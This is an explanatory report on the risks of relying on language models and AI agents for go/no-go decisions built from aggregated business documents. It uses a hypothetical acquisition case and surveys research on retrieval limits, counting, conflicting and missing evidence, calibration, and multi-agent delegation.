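# Risks of using language models for go/no-go decisions on aggregated business data

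## How many documents become one go/no-go recommendation

A go/no-go recommendation is advice on whether to proceed with a particular case, such as an acquisition, a loan, a bid or a contract. Someone must first read the documents, usually a large number of them. In a company sale, the seller opens a data room, a closed folder of documents for that deal's reviewers, and the buyer's lawyers and accountants work through it against a deadline. Credit departments review loan files in much the same way, and public bodies review tenders. Companies have begun to use language models for this reading, and in some cases the model also drafts the recommendation.

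A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word. Large enough models can also answer questions, summarise and reason. In *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making*, Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim (2024) argued that computers could therefore do business strategy, because strategists work from text (news, market reports) and produce text (plans, memos).

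An AI agent is a model that can plan towards a goal, adapt over a task of many steps and act on its surroundings with little or no human oversight, for example by creating files or delegating to other agents, according to the definition in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). In a data room, an agent searches folders, opens files and runs calculations. Retrieval selects the relevant passages from a large collection and gives them to the model, so that it doesn't have to take in everything at once. In some tools, a lead model instead divides the documents among workers, which are other models or copies of itself, and writes the report from what they send back.

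### An invented case: Marlow Pumps

In this hypothetical example, a firm is considering buying a company called Marlow Pumps. The data room holds 200 documents: 70 customer contracts and amendments, 40 employment contracts, 36 monthly management reports, 20 leases, 8 sets of accounts, 6 loan agreements and 20 other documents, such as board minutes and lawyers' letters. The firm gives a model access to the data room and asks it for a go/no-go recommendation and the probability that the deal succeeds. The deal counts as a success if, after five years, the purchase has earned more than it cost.

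All 200 documents are honest. Poisoning, in which someone plants false documents to steer the answer, is a separate problem.

Seven things have to happen between the folder and the signature, and each lets in an error of its own.

| Stage | The work at Marlow | The error that can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Pick out the documents that bear on the decision | Lost evidence: the tool never opens the side letter that lets the largest customer leave after a sale |
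| Extract | Take a figure, date or clause from the page | Misreading, or an invented figure where the page has none |
| Reconcile | Settle which version holds, the 2021 contract or its 2024 amendment | A vanished contradiction: the report gives one value and omits the other |
| Total | Add up the debt across six loan agreements | A miscount: one loan goes in twice, or not at all |
| Weigh | Judge how much each finding matters to the deal | Wrong emphasis: a small lawsuit gets as much weight as the customer's right to leave |
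| Recommend | Turn the findings into go or no-go, with a stated chance | Overconfidence, an answer that shifts with the wording, or an answer where the evidence does not suffice for one |
| Sign | A named person accepts the advice | Unchecked reliance: the director signs without opening a single source |

Tools hand over to people at different points in this process. *From Data Room to Report* (Hübers, Uedelhoven et al., 2026) describes LEXI, a system that German researchers developed with a corporate law firm. LEXI assigns each document one or more of 72 types, which determine the questions sent to the model with the text. The model must support each answer with a quotation and page number, or return "not_found" instead of guessing. Lawyers supply every recommendation and risk rating, and the drafting model may not change them.

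LEXI resolves conflicts within a long document by cutting it into overlapping pieces, reading them separately and then calling the model once more to settle conflicts between them. It does not yet match amendments to their contracts, spot duplicates or trace ownership across documents. These features are planned, and at Marlow those jobs make up most of the reconciling. The later stages of LEXI have also been tested less than the first. On two real data rooms, of 76 and 73 documents, the largest model with its reasoning mode on ranked the correct document type first for 98% and 95% of documents, while the smallest model without that mode did so for 67% and 73%. For extraction, the team checked 41 answers and found them all correct, but they call this too few for a robust estimate. They had not yet formally evaluated the report stage.

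*A Multi-Agent Orchestration Framework for Venture Capital Due Diligence* (Alexandrou and Pramatari, 2026) describes a pipeline in use at a Greek venture-capital fund. Some agents gather market news and company filings, others condense them, and a later one writes the executive summary, scores the company's attractiveness and drafts recommendations for the next 30 to 180 days. Where the sources yield no financial figures, the report prints "Not Found" instead of a number. This safeguard covers the extraction stage but not the scores. Alexandrou and Pramatari acknowledge that repeated runs on identical inputs may produce different syntheses, and they have not measured how much the syntheses vary.

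A wrong final answer seldom shows which stage failed. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026), an audit of agents in a synthetic data room, lists several possible causes. The agent may not find the evidence, may find it without the passage reaching the model's input, may misread or miscombine it, or may break the required answer format. The grader can also wrongly reject a good answer. Identifying the cause matters in practice because a missed file requires better search, while a misreading requires a model that reads more accurately.

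Early errors are especially troublesome because every later stage builds on them. If the agent drops a filter while collecting Marlow's sales, the total, the growth rate and the valuation will be consistent with one another but wrong. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes this pattern in agents generally, and its examples include over-counting. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) traced 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems back to the first fault, which at the median occurred less than a fifth of the way through. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the error appeared before the failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. Most of the runs involved web-research questions rather than data rooms, and a language model annotated them, so the percentages will not apply exactly to Marlow. Still, they give a reason to doubt that an agent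 that has read both the contract and the amendment will notice that the two conflict.

The last stage is the only one a person performs. The director who signs for Marlow answers to shareholders and perhaps to a court. Sánchez points out that the model bears none of the consequences.

### False go, false no-go and the 70% line

A false go is advice to proceed with a deal that then fails, and a false no-go is advice to decline a deal that would have succeeded. No reviewer avoids both, and a rule that reduces one tends to increase the other. The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz worked out this trade-off for organisations in the 1980s. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) summarises their result: a chain in which everyone must approve filters out bad proposals but loses some good ones, while a system in which one approval suffices keeps more good proposals but lets more bad ones through.

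Suppose the model and a lawyer each approve 80% of good deals and 20% of bad ones, and make their mistakes independently. If the firm needs both approvals, 64% of good deals and 4% of bad ones get through. If either approval is enough, 96% of good deals and 36% of bad ones do. Which rule is better depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, show for panels of AI judges that the best rule gets stricter as false acceptances become more harmful.

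The 4% figure also holds only if the models' mistakes are unrelated, and they are not. Li and Hai collected 174,384 approve-or-reject votes from 28 models on fact checking, mathematics, code and common misconceptions. Models often got the same cases wrong, even when they came from different families, and taking the majority of three runs of the same model hardly reduced the losses. A second model is therefore a weaker safeguard than the multiplication implies.

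How sure should the firm be before it buys? Medicine has had an answer for almost fifty years, in a rule by Pauker and Kassirer for deciding whether to treat a patient who may or may not be ill. Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024), in *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*, set out its derivation, which starts from the four combinations of acting or not acting with being right or wrong. For an acquisition it goes as follows. Let *G* be the gain if the deal succeeds, *L* the loss if it fails and *p* the chance of success. Staying out brings zero either way. Then

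expected gain from going ahead = *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*

and this is above zero only when

*p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*).

If *G* is 6 million and *L* is 14 million for Marlow, the threshold is 14/20, or 70%. A deal that is more likely than not to succeed can still be a clear no-go, because failure would lose more than twice what success would gain.

Now the tool returns "go" with a 90% chance of success. If that probability is accurate, the expected result is 0.9 × 6 − 0.1 × 14 = 4.0 million. But if only 65% of the deals the tool rates at 90% succeed, the expected result is 0.65 × 6 − 0.35 × 14, a loss of 1.0 million, and the report could look the same in both cases.

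Calibration is the match between a model's stated confidence and how often its answers are right. Language models are often overconfident in tests, meaning that their stated confidence is higher than their share of right answers. At Marlow, each percentage point is worth 0.2 million, so an overstatement of 25 points changes the expected result by 5 million. The overstatement changes the decision only if it moves the figure across the threshold. If the true rate had been 75%, the deal would still have been a go, worth 1.0 million instead of 4.0 million.

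Missing a document can change the chance of success the firm needs to go ahead, as well as the estimate of that chance. If a guarantee in one of the loan agreements would raise the loss on failure to 24 million, the firm needs an 80% chance of success rather than 70%. A tool that overlooks the guarantee may estimate the chance correctly and still give the wrong advice.

The rule requires someone to quantify the costs beforehand, which often nobody can do. Nixon and colleagues centre their paper on this weakness and propose starting from the probability instead. At a 65% chance of success, going ahead is worthwhile only if the gain is at least 0.54 times the loss (0.35 divided by 0.65). A board that cannot agree on figures of 6 million and 14 million may still be able to say whether it believes the gain is that large relative to the loss. The simple form of the rule also gives a million lost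 the same weight as a million gained, so a 70% threshold is too low if losing 14 million would ruin the buyer.

### Twenty facts at 98% each

Say the decision on Marlow needs 20 facts and the tool gets each one right 98% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.98 to the 20th power, or about 67%. About one report in three would have at least one of these facts wrong.

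*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) gives the general formula, *p* to the power *t* for *t* steps with accuracy *p* per step, and notes that small improvements per step greatly increase the chance of completing a long task correctly. At 99% accuracy per fact, the 67% becomes 82%, and at 99.5% it becomes 90%.

This calculation is a benchmark, but it is a poor forecast, mainly because errors are not independent. If each fact has a 98% chance of being correct, the chance that a report has no errors can be anywhere from 60% to 98%. It is 60% if no two errors ever occur in the same report. It is 98% if errors always occur together, for example because the tool mistook euros for dollars throughout, and then every fact in the other 2% of reports is wrong.

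*APIFlow-Bench* (2026) directly tests the independence assumption, though on software tasks rather than documents. Agents worked through chains of up to 20 dependent subtasks on simulated web services. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the subtasks when given them one at a time. Under independence, it would be expected to complete about 35% of chains of 20, but it completed 72.7%. Part of the gap comes from the grading, since a chain did not have to pass every intermediate check again. Another likely reason is that a model that handles the early steps of a task tends to handle the later ones. Models can also catch and correct their own mistakes, which the simple formula rules out.

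The 20 facts do not matter equally. The recommendation can still be sound if the report gets a warehouse address wrong, but probably not if it omits the side letter from the largest customer. If only five facts are decisive, 98% accuracy on each gives about a 90% chance that all five are right. But nobody knows which five are decisive until the facts have been weighed, and that weighing depends on the facts themselves.

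### Why checking the answer is hard

A reader can check an extracted figure by looking it up in the documents, but a synthesis is harder to check because it combines several documents and may not appear in any one of them. "Marlow would lose 38% of its revenue if the largest customer left, and the sale gives that customer the right to leave" might rest on a contract, a side letter and a year of management reports. Sánchez gives an example from credit work, in which an associate asks whether a fund may add to a position. The answer requires the version of the fund's mandate in force on the day of the meeting, the concentration clause in that mandate and the current net asset value from a month-end report, and none of these documents refers to the others. Anyone checking the answer has to rebuild it, unless the tool supplies a receipt for each claim, which is a pointer to the supporting passage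 that a third party can open.

The other remedy is to wait and see what happens, but this works only when the firm goes ahead. If it declines Marlow, it will never learn how the purchase would have turned out. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) recalls meeting it as a consultant to a company that wanted to automate small loans. Repayment records showed who was right when a loan officer had lent and the model would have refused, but there were no such records when the officer had refused and the model would have lent. Similarly, a firm that follows a tool's advice will discover the tool's false gos but not its false no-gos.

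Outcomes can be missing for most of the data. For the American online lender LendingClub, *Hidden Tails* (2026) counts 390,644 applications in 2012, of which 337,277 were rejected. For that 86%, nobody can observe whether the applicant would have repaid the loan. The result of a no-go does sometimes become visible, mostly in famous cases. The venture-capital firm Bessemer keeps an "anti-portfolio" of investments it turned down, and Fortune (2016) reports that a Bessemer partner brushed off a Facebook founder in 2004, saying that Friendster already existed. That false no-go became visible because other investors said yes and the company grew enormous. But if a rival buys Marlow and does well with it, the firm that turned it down learns little, since the rival brings different managers and customers.

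Even for the deals that go ahead, one outcome is weak evidence of whether the advice was good. Going ahead with a deal that has a 75% chance of success can be sound advice, even though such deals fail one time in four. Luck can also make the tool look better than it is. If deals it rates at 90% really succeed 65% of the time, a firm that makes three such purchases has a 27% chance of seeing all three succeed, after which it will probably trust the tool more. Csaszar and colleagues list delayed and noisy feedback among the things that make strategic decisions hard. A firm that buys one company every two years would need decades to collect a usable sample.

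A model's confidence in its recommendation does not show that the recommendation is sound. Testing whether that confidence is calibrated requires known right answers, which do not exist for many recommendations. Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, add that a model may express high confidence yet reverse its advice when someone repeats the question or rephrases it without changing the decision.

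### What kinds of evidence there are

Researchers have worked around these obstacles in different ways, all of them incomplete. The cleanest method is to plant facts in documents that the evaluators write or alter themselves, so they know the right answer and can check whether a buried clause or a contradiction reaches the report. Such tests can show that an error occurs and, with care, at which stage, but not how often real data rooms contain the same problem.

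Tests of stated confidence compare the model's percentages with its results over many questions. They can show, for example, that the model is right 65% of the time when it states 90% confidence, but that figure is an average and applies only to the kind of question tested. Where no right answer exists, researchers can still give the model the same case repeatedly or in different words. A firm can't rely on an answer that flips when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't, though an answer that stays the same may still be wrong.

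Audits of sources check whether the passages cited in a finished report support its claims. They catch invented claims well but omissions badly, because a missing side letter leaves no citation to check. Benchmarks of complete business tasks come closer to the work as a whole, but they don't assess its stages separately. They also often rely on a model judge, a language model that grades another model's output and makes errors of its own. Some studies compare models with experts. Csaszar and colleagues, working with models of the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generation, found that a model's ratings of business plans in a start-up competition correlated positively with those of experienced investors. That measures agreement with investors, who have no record of the plans they wrongly turned down.

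Unlike these designs, experiments with managers include the person who signs off on the decision. They give some participants a model's advice and others none, then compare their decisions. These experiments are the best evidence on whether people catch a tool's errors or adopt them, though the participants rarely have 14 million of their own firm's money at stake. Reports from deployed tools and surveys of users cover decisions with real stakes, but they usually don't count the cases in which nobody noticed anything wrong.

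## Tests with planted facts: totals, contradictions and lost evidence

Suppose 24 of Marlow's customers have contracts that let them cancel after a sale, and the buyer asks the tool how many there are. If the tool relies on retrieval, it ranks passages by how closely they match the question and gives the model the top *k*. With *k* = 10, the model can find at most ten of the 24 customers, however capable it is, and it will probably find fewer. If three of the ten passages come from lawyers' letters about such clauses, and two of the other seven come from the same contract, the passages cover only six customers, and even a careful reader of them would answer six.

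A larger *k* raises the cap, and with *k* = 50 all 24 customers could fit. But nobody can choose the right *k* in advance, because the buyer is trying to find out how many contracts qualify. The answer "six" also looks no different from a correct count, and a buyer might accept the risk of losing six customers but not 24.

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregation Queries over Unstructured Text*, describe this as the difference between having to "find all" and having to "find one". Retrieval was developed for questions that a few good passages can answer, and whatever it leaves out is lost to every later step. Their benchmark has 362 questions, such as how many datasets in a collection of research papers serve a given purpose. They mixed the papers with unrelated documents, so that in the most extreme case only 0.85% of the material was relevant. Their alternative to top-*k* retrieval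 first resolves any ambiguity in the question, then filters the whole collection in rounds, keeping the discarded passages in case it has cut too much, and finally merges duplicates. In the best case, it found five times as much of the evidence as the strong retrieval systems and agents they compared it with.

### When the model reads everything

The obvious remedy is to skip retrieval and give the model every document. *OOLONG* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models count when they are given the whole collection. Half of the benchmark strings together short texts, such as text messages, headlines and app reviews, each with a date and a user number. Each text is easy to label, for instance as spam or not spam. The model must work out how many texts carry a label, which user has the most, or whether a label became more common after a certain date. The other half uses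 transcripts of a Dungeons & Dragons show, for which fans had recorded every dice roll and spell by hand.

The scores fall steeply as the input grows. On the short texts, Gemini 3 Pro scored 90.9 out of 100 with 8,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of input and 62.4 with 128,000, while GPT-5 fell from 85.6 to 46.4. On the transcripts, GPT-5 fell from 58.7 at 55,000 tokens to 36.5 at 175,000. A buyer would also judge errors more strictly than the scoring does. A count that is off by *d* earns 0.75 to the power *d*, so an error of one earns 0.75 and an error of five earns 0.24.

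When Bertsch and colleagues printed the correct label next to each text, the four models they tried gained between 0.8 and 10.9 points, so most of the loss came from picking out the relevant items and counting them rather than from reading each one. On the shorter transcripts, GPT-5 scored 16 to 18 points lower with a search tool and the ability to run code than when it read the text directly.

A model can also score low because it leaves many questions unanswered. With 256,000 tokens of short texts, GPT-5 attempted 83% of the questions and got 44.5% of those right, while the later GPT-5.2 attempted only 32% and got 52.8% of those right. GPT-5.2 therefore scored far lower, but it gave wrong answers to only about 15% of all questions, against 46% for GPT-5. That may be better for an acquisition, since a buyer who learns that the tool cannot count the contracts can ask a lawyer to do it.

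Newer models still have the problem, though the software around a model makes a large difference. In *LCM* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 on its own scored below 20 on the longest inputs, which ran to a million tokens. Its average over all lengths was about 46 alone, 70.3 inside Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code and 74.8 inside another agent, Volt. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (October 2026) still listed the short-text half of Oolong among the tests that frontier models had not saturated, and found that GPT-5.4's performance began to fall at around 40,000 tokens. The paper's system splits the input among agents that each see at most 8,000 tokens. This brought a small model level with GPT-5.4 on longer inputs, but errors in labelling items and merging partial results compounded as the documents grew.

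Models can handle some tasks well on long input. Kimi K3 scores 88.7% on Artificial Analysis' *AA-LCR v1.1*, which tests reasoning over 10,000 to 100,000 tokens of documents. A model can therefore draw sound conclusions from a long file and still be a poor choice for counting everything in it.

*Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (Roig, 2025) tests models on synthetic business documents, which Oolong does not include. Its method, RIKER, fills a database with invented landlords, tenants, rents and sales staff, then uses templates to turn the data into leases, field reports and staff evaluations. A database query gives the right answer to questions such as how much rent a landlord collects in a given month, so the scoring needs no model judge. Roig tested 33 open-weight models, which anyone can download, and ran each one eight times.

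With 110 documents (about 32,000 tokens), several models did as well on questions across documents as on questions about a single one, but a gap opened as the collection grew. Between 110 and 369 documents, GLM-4.5's accuracy rose from 93.6% to 94.8% on single-document questions but fell from 94.6% to 68.5% on questions across documents. With 637 documents, the best model, Qwen3-Next-80B, correctly answered 88.8% of single-document questions and 59.6% of questions across documents. A firm that tested GLM-4.5 by looking up a few individual rents would not have noticed the decline.

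Marlow's 200 documents could be more than the better models can handle, even if the count appears to be within their range, because RIKER's documents average only about 300 tokens, less than a page, and one commercial lease can be a hundred times longer. Roig works for an AI vendor, Kamiwaza, and the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to today's best tools. Roig also claims only that a system that cannot extract known facts from synthetic documents will fail on real ones, and says that a good score does not guarantee success.

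### Giving the count to a separate program

A separate counter can do the counting for a language model. Song, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Mergeable Model-Side Aggregation States for Long-Context Language Models*, attached a small counter to the model and updated it as the records came in. They used HyperLogLog, an established method for estimating how many different names appear in a long list with many repeats.

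The method passes each name through a hash function, which turns it into a fixed number that looks random. One part of that number picks one of 2,048 slots, and the other part gives a rank. Each slot keeps the highest rank it has received. A repeated name produces the same slot and rank, so the customer does not count twice. High ranks are rare, so high values across the slots indicate many different names. To combine the counts from two folders, the program takes the higher value in each slot. With *m* slots the typical error is about 1.04/√*m*, or 2.3% for 2,048, and it does not grow with the length of the list.

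Song and colleagues tested this on 174 tasks built from Oolong's records, in which the model had to choose between two actions based on a count. With the counter, a Qwen model chose correctly in 92.0% of tasks and a Gemma model in 99.4%. The best results from reading the full records were 31.0% and 43.1%. Part of that gap came from 80 tasks that were too long for the models to read and were counted as failures. On the other 94, accuracy was still higher with the counter, at 96.8% compared with 57.4% for Qwen and 100% compared with 79.8% for Gemma.

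Both models did even better when they wrote a short program to do the counting, getting every answer right on a larger set of 1,200 tasks. The counter needs far less output from the model, though, which matters for a stream of a million records. A spreadsheet is enough for Marlow's six loan agreements.

A major limitation of these results is that the records were already labelled. Song and colleagues took each item's category and user number from the dataset, so their main tests did not cover turning documents into records. At Marlow, a person or program must first determine whether "Harrow Water Ltd" and "Harrow Water Group" are the same customer, and whether a 2023 loan amendment creates a new debt or changes an old one. If those entries are wrong, the total will be wrong even if the program adds them correctly.

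Reading figures from scanned pages is still unreliable. *TreasuryQA Bench* (Tambi, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) gave ten agents 70 questions about 1,435 scanned volumes of US Treasury accounts. The documents are real and contain no planted facts, but the researchers computed each answer with a program and checked it against the scan. The best agent, Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code, got 64.8% of its attempts right, and the worst got 16.7%. Most failed attempts returned a wrong number rather than none, and the most common cause was a misread digit.

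One question asked for a 1945 balance of $6,679,298,407.45, in which a faint 8 looks like a 6. Sixteen of the 30 attempts gave a 6 instead. An error of $2,000 in $6.7 billion would not change anyone's decision, but the same kind of error in the first digit could. Repeating the question is a weak check, because in 72 of the 700 pairings of agent and task, the agent gave the same wrong number all three times. Checking the arithmetic is better, because receipts minus withdrawals on the page with the 1945 balance gives the correct figure. An agent that compared this result with the balance it had read would have caught the mistake.

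### Contradictions that disappear before the report

Adding up Marlow's debt also assumes that the documents agree on what the debts are. If the accounts put one loan at 8.2 million and the lender's letter puts it at 9.1 million, a good report includes both figures and the question of which is right. *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents report such conflicts, and traced where the conflict was lost when they didn't.

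The researchers started from 11 due-diligence tasks in a benchmark by the legal-AI company Harvey, in which an agent reviews folders of documents and writes a report on the red flags. They picked numbers that recur in the files and changed them in some folders but not in others, creating 73 conflicts, five to seven per task. The agents received the ordinary instructions, with no hint that anything was inconsistent. To score, a report had to flag the discrepancy, call for someone to reconcile it and treat the two figures accurately.

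The tests ran three small models, GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, under three rules. Under the first, a single agent inspected the files and wrote the report. Under the second, a lead agent could read the files, create workers, or do both. Under the third, the lead had to divide the files among workers and could not open any source itself. Every model ran each task twice under each rule, at about the same cost, which gives 438 chances per rule to catch a conflict.

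To find where conflicts disappear, Zhang and colleagues followed both halves of each pair through the process. Their measure, pair recall, is calculated separately at each stage:

pair recall = planted conflicts with both figures present at that stage / all planted conflicts

A report gets credit on this measure for including both conflicting figures, but none for including only one, because nobody can spot a contradiction from a single figure. A model judge separately scored whether the report recognised the conflict.

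| Rule | Both figures read in the files | Both figures available to the lead | Both figures in the report | Conflict flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent alone | 50.2% | 50.2% | 18.3% | 16.2% |
| Delegation optional | 62.8% | 54.8% | 25.8% | 24.2% |
| Delegation forced | 68.7% | 24.4% | 15.8% | 13.2% |

Forced delegation led to the most thorough reading of the documents but the fewest reported conflicts. Together, the workers read both conflicting figures in 301 of the 438 cases, but they included both in what they wrote in only 106 of those. The lead could not look at the files, so it could not detect the other 195 contradictions.

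A worker has little reason to pass on a figure that looks normal. At Marlow, the worker with the accounts would read 8.2 million and the worker with the lenders' letters would read 9.1 million. Both could write accurate summaries and leave the loan out, because the figures are alarming only when compared. At least one half of a conflict was missing from the workers' messages in 73.2% of cases when two different workers had read the halves, and in 50.5% when a single worker had read both.

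Zhang and colleagues then compared forced delegation with the lone agent on the same conflicts. In the 111 cases where one worker had read both figures, forced delegation flagged 34.2% and the lone agent 22.5%. In the 190 cases where the figures were split between workers, forced delegation flagged 10.0% and the lone agent 18.9%. Delegation can therefore help if the same worker receives both conflicting documents, but whoever divides up the files doesn't yet know which ones conflict.

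Even when both figures reached the lead, it often missed the conflict. It flagged 72.2% of conflicts when a single contributor sent both figures, but only 17.1% when the figures arrived in separate messages. A worker that sends both figures may already have flagged the conflict, so the lead only has to copy the warning. When the figures arrive separately, the lead has to detect the conflict itself.

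Even without handoffs, the lone agent read both figures in half the cases and flagged the conflict in fewer than one in six. Working alone, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 each flagged 15.8% of the conflicts, but they missed the rest for different reasons. Haiku read both figures for only 21.2% of the conflicts, mostly because it failed to open the right files. GPT-5.6 Luna read both for 69.9% but usually did not flag the conflict. Better search would therefore help Haiku much more than GPT-5.6 Luna.

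Optional delegation did best for all three models, though most of the gain came from Haiku, which nearly doubled its detection rate to 30.1%. Haiku created workers in every run. The two GPT models did so in fewer than half of theirs, and their workers passed on both figures in just one case out of 146 for each model. With those two models, then, optional delegation mainly meant that the lead agent read the files itself. A buyer choosing a tool might conclude that the agent writing the report should be able to open the sources, and that the workers' shares of the files should overlap.

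The loss between workers and lead is large and appears in all three models, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The difference between 16.2% and 13.2% is much weaker evidence. It amounts to 13 of 438 conflicts, each report covered several conflicts, and there were only 11 tasks and two runs per model. Forced delegation lowered detection for the two GPT models and slightly raised it for Haiku. The rule also combines three changes (compulsory workers, separate shares of the files and a lead that cannot read them), and the study does not separate their effects.

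All three models tested are small and cheap, and larger ones might detect more. Claude Sonnet 5 graded the reports, and a manual check found three cases in which it had given credit for a comparison other than the planted one. Model judges are prone to accepting near misses. Tambi and colleagues found that one passed 32 wrong answers, most of them off by a single digit, even though it had been given the correct answers.

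Planted conflicts are also simpler than real ones. Every conflict in this test was between two numbers, whereas two clauses at Marlow might conflict in a way that only a lawyer who knows how a court would read them would notice. The score does not penalize false alarms, so a report that questioned every figure in the folder could score very well and still be useless to the buyer.

### Old versions and corrected records

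Business documents often disagree without either one being wrong. Marlow's 2021 contract and its 2024 amendment are both genuine, and which price applies depends on the date. A buyer checking whether Marlow overcharged a customer in 2023 needs the 2021 price.

*MMEnterprise-Bench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) simulates 30 office projects in which coworkers share results, find errors and correct them, while the earlier messages, slides and reports stay on file. Its 1,613 questions draw on 7,140 records. Some questions are about values that differ between sources, and others are about what a value was at an earlier time.

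GPT-5.6 Sol, the best of the ten models overall, correctly answered 67.5% of questions about plainly stated facts when given ten retrieved records. It correctly answered 36.3% of questions where sources disagreed and 32.5% of questions about an earlier state. With fifty records, these scores rose to 77.6%, 55.2% and 56.1%. Much of the weakness therefore came from the search, which found only 41.3% of the necessary evidence at ten records and 57.0% at fifty. Weaker models could not use the extra records, and Qwen3.5-2B got slightly worse when the number went from 50 to 100.

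Some of the errors were unrelated to search. In one project, the team had moved a deadline from 1 September to 2 September, and both dates were in the conversation. The model gave the current deadline correctly, but when asked for the deadline immediately before the change, it gave 2 September again. The test itself may still contain some errors, because Lee and colleagues used language models to write the records and most of the questions, and GPT-5.6 Luna to grade the answers. However, three reviewers examined 50 of the questions that had passed the automatic checks and rejected none.

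Those questions also direct the model to the disputed value. In *EnterpriseRAG*, Miao, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model mentions a conflict when the user only asks for an answer. They paired 491 real queries from a working system, in fields such as law, finance and medicine, with faulty sets of documents to make 983 test cases. In 309 of these, the passages contradicted each other. The model had the contradictory passages in its input, so a failed search could not explain a missed conflict. The best of 13 models, DeepSeek-R1, recognised 44.3% of the conflicts, and GPT-4.1 recognised 18.5%.

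Some cases included an instruction on how to handle such problems, for example to cite both sources when they disagree. All 13 models recognised significantly more conflicts in those cases. Miao and colleagues did not assign the instruction at random, so the cases may have differed in other ways, but adding such a line takes little effort. A model may still miss it among other instructions. The model that followed instructions best met 83.8% of the individual requirements, but only 26.8% of its answers met all of them. The models date from 2025 and were graded by a language model, whose verdicts matched those of human experts 88% of the time on 150 cases.

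### Evidence that is not in the folder

Missing documents are harder to detect than contradictions, which leave two figures to compare. If the seller has forgotten to upload the largest customer's side letter, no document in the data room looks wrong.

Researchers have mostly studied an easier problem, in which someone asks the model about the missing fact. RIKER includes questions about people and companies that appear nowhere in its documents, so any specific answer is invented. A model that is good at finding facts can still invent answers to these questions. With 369 documents, Llama 4 Maverick got 83.4% of the ordinary single-document questions right but invented answers to 47.1% of the questions about absent people and companies, compared with 7.9% for GLM-4.5.

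Miao and colleagues made the task harder by supplying passages that were on topic but did not contain the answer. Across 227 such cases, the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, correctly declined to answer in 42.7%, and the worst in 6.6%. Explicit instructions helped much less than they had with contradictions, and the improvement was statistically significant for only two of the 13 models. To decline, a model must judge that everything it has read is insufficient, whereas a contradiction is visible in the text.

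Retrieving more records can make it harder for a model to recognise when they don't contain the answer. On the 87 unanswerable questions in MMEnterprise-Bench, Gemini 3.8 Flash was right 87.4% of the time with ten retrieved records and 74.7% with fifty, perhaps because the larger set contained more material that resembled an answer. GPT-5.6 Sol instead improved with the larger set, from 65.5% to 72.4%.

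*AbsenceBench* (2025) is closer to the side-letter case because it tests whether models can notice a gap for themselves. The researchers removed pieces from poems, number sequences and software changes, then gave the model both the original and the shortened version and asked what was missing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, among the best models at the time, reached 69.6% on a score that combines the share of missing pieces it found with the share of its claims that were right, even though the texts averaged only 5,000 tokens. *AbsenceBench* suggests that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each part of its input to the others, because a gap leaves nothing to attend to. An ordinary program could easily solve the same task by comparing the two versions line by line.

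A reviewer of a real data room has no original to compare it against and has to rely on indirect clues, such as a contract that mentions a side letter, a board minute that refers to a lawsuit with no file of its own, or 35 monthly reports for a 36-month period. Lawyers therefore work from a list of the documents a company of that kind ought to have, and ask the seller for any that are absent. A tool could use the same list, which would replace an unprompted search for gaps with a series of direct questions. The model would still have to answer that a document is missing when the folder contains a similar one, and models usually failed to do that in the tests by Miao and colleagues.

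## Tests of stated confidence and of declining to answer

A tool that misses Marlow's side letter does less harm if it attaches a low probability to its advice, because the buyer then knows to look further. In a September 2026 audit of agents in a synthetic data room, Sánchez measured how often models give such a warning.

The audit has 41 questions about an invented collection of company filings, credit memos, committee minutes and fund mandates. Sánchez ran one flagship model from each of six companies three times on every question under two conditions. The folder held only the documents that contain the answer in the clean condition, and the whole collection in the buried condition. The models worked as agents and had to return an answer, a confidence from 0 to 100 and a list of the files supporting the answer.

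| Model | Right answers, clean | Right answers, buried | Cost per right answer, clean | Cost per right answer, buried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 82.9% | 78.9% | $0.06 | $0.37 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 89.4% | 77.9% | $0.12 | $0.82 |
| GLM-5.3 (Zhipu) | 89.4% | 80.5% | $0.11 | $0.59 |
| Qwen3.8-Max (Alibaba) | 87.0% | 74.0% | $0.17 | $0.78 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 85.2% | 67.5% | $0.18 | $1.20 |
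| Muse Spark 1.2 (Meta) | 82.9% | 74.0% | $0.40 | $0.61 |

All six models were less accurate with the whole room, by between 4 and 18 percentage points. A right answer cost 1.6 times as much for Muse Spark and between 4.7 and 7 times as much for the others. Even $1.20 is negligible beside the 14 million the buyer could lose on Marlow, so the lost accuracy matters far more than the added cost.

With only 41 questions, the size of each loss is uncertain. After removing two faulty questions, Sánchez found that only the losses of Qwen3.8-Max and Gemini 3.1 Pro were clearly larger than chance could explain. Almost all the differences between models in the buried condition were within the margin of error, so the table does not help in choosing which model to buy.

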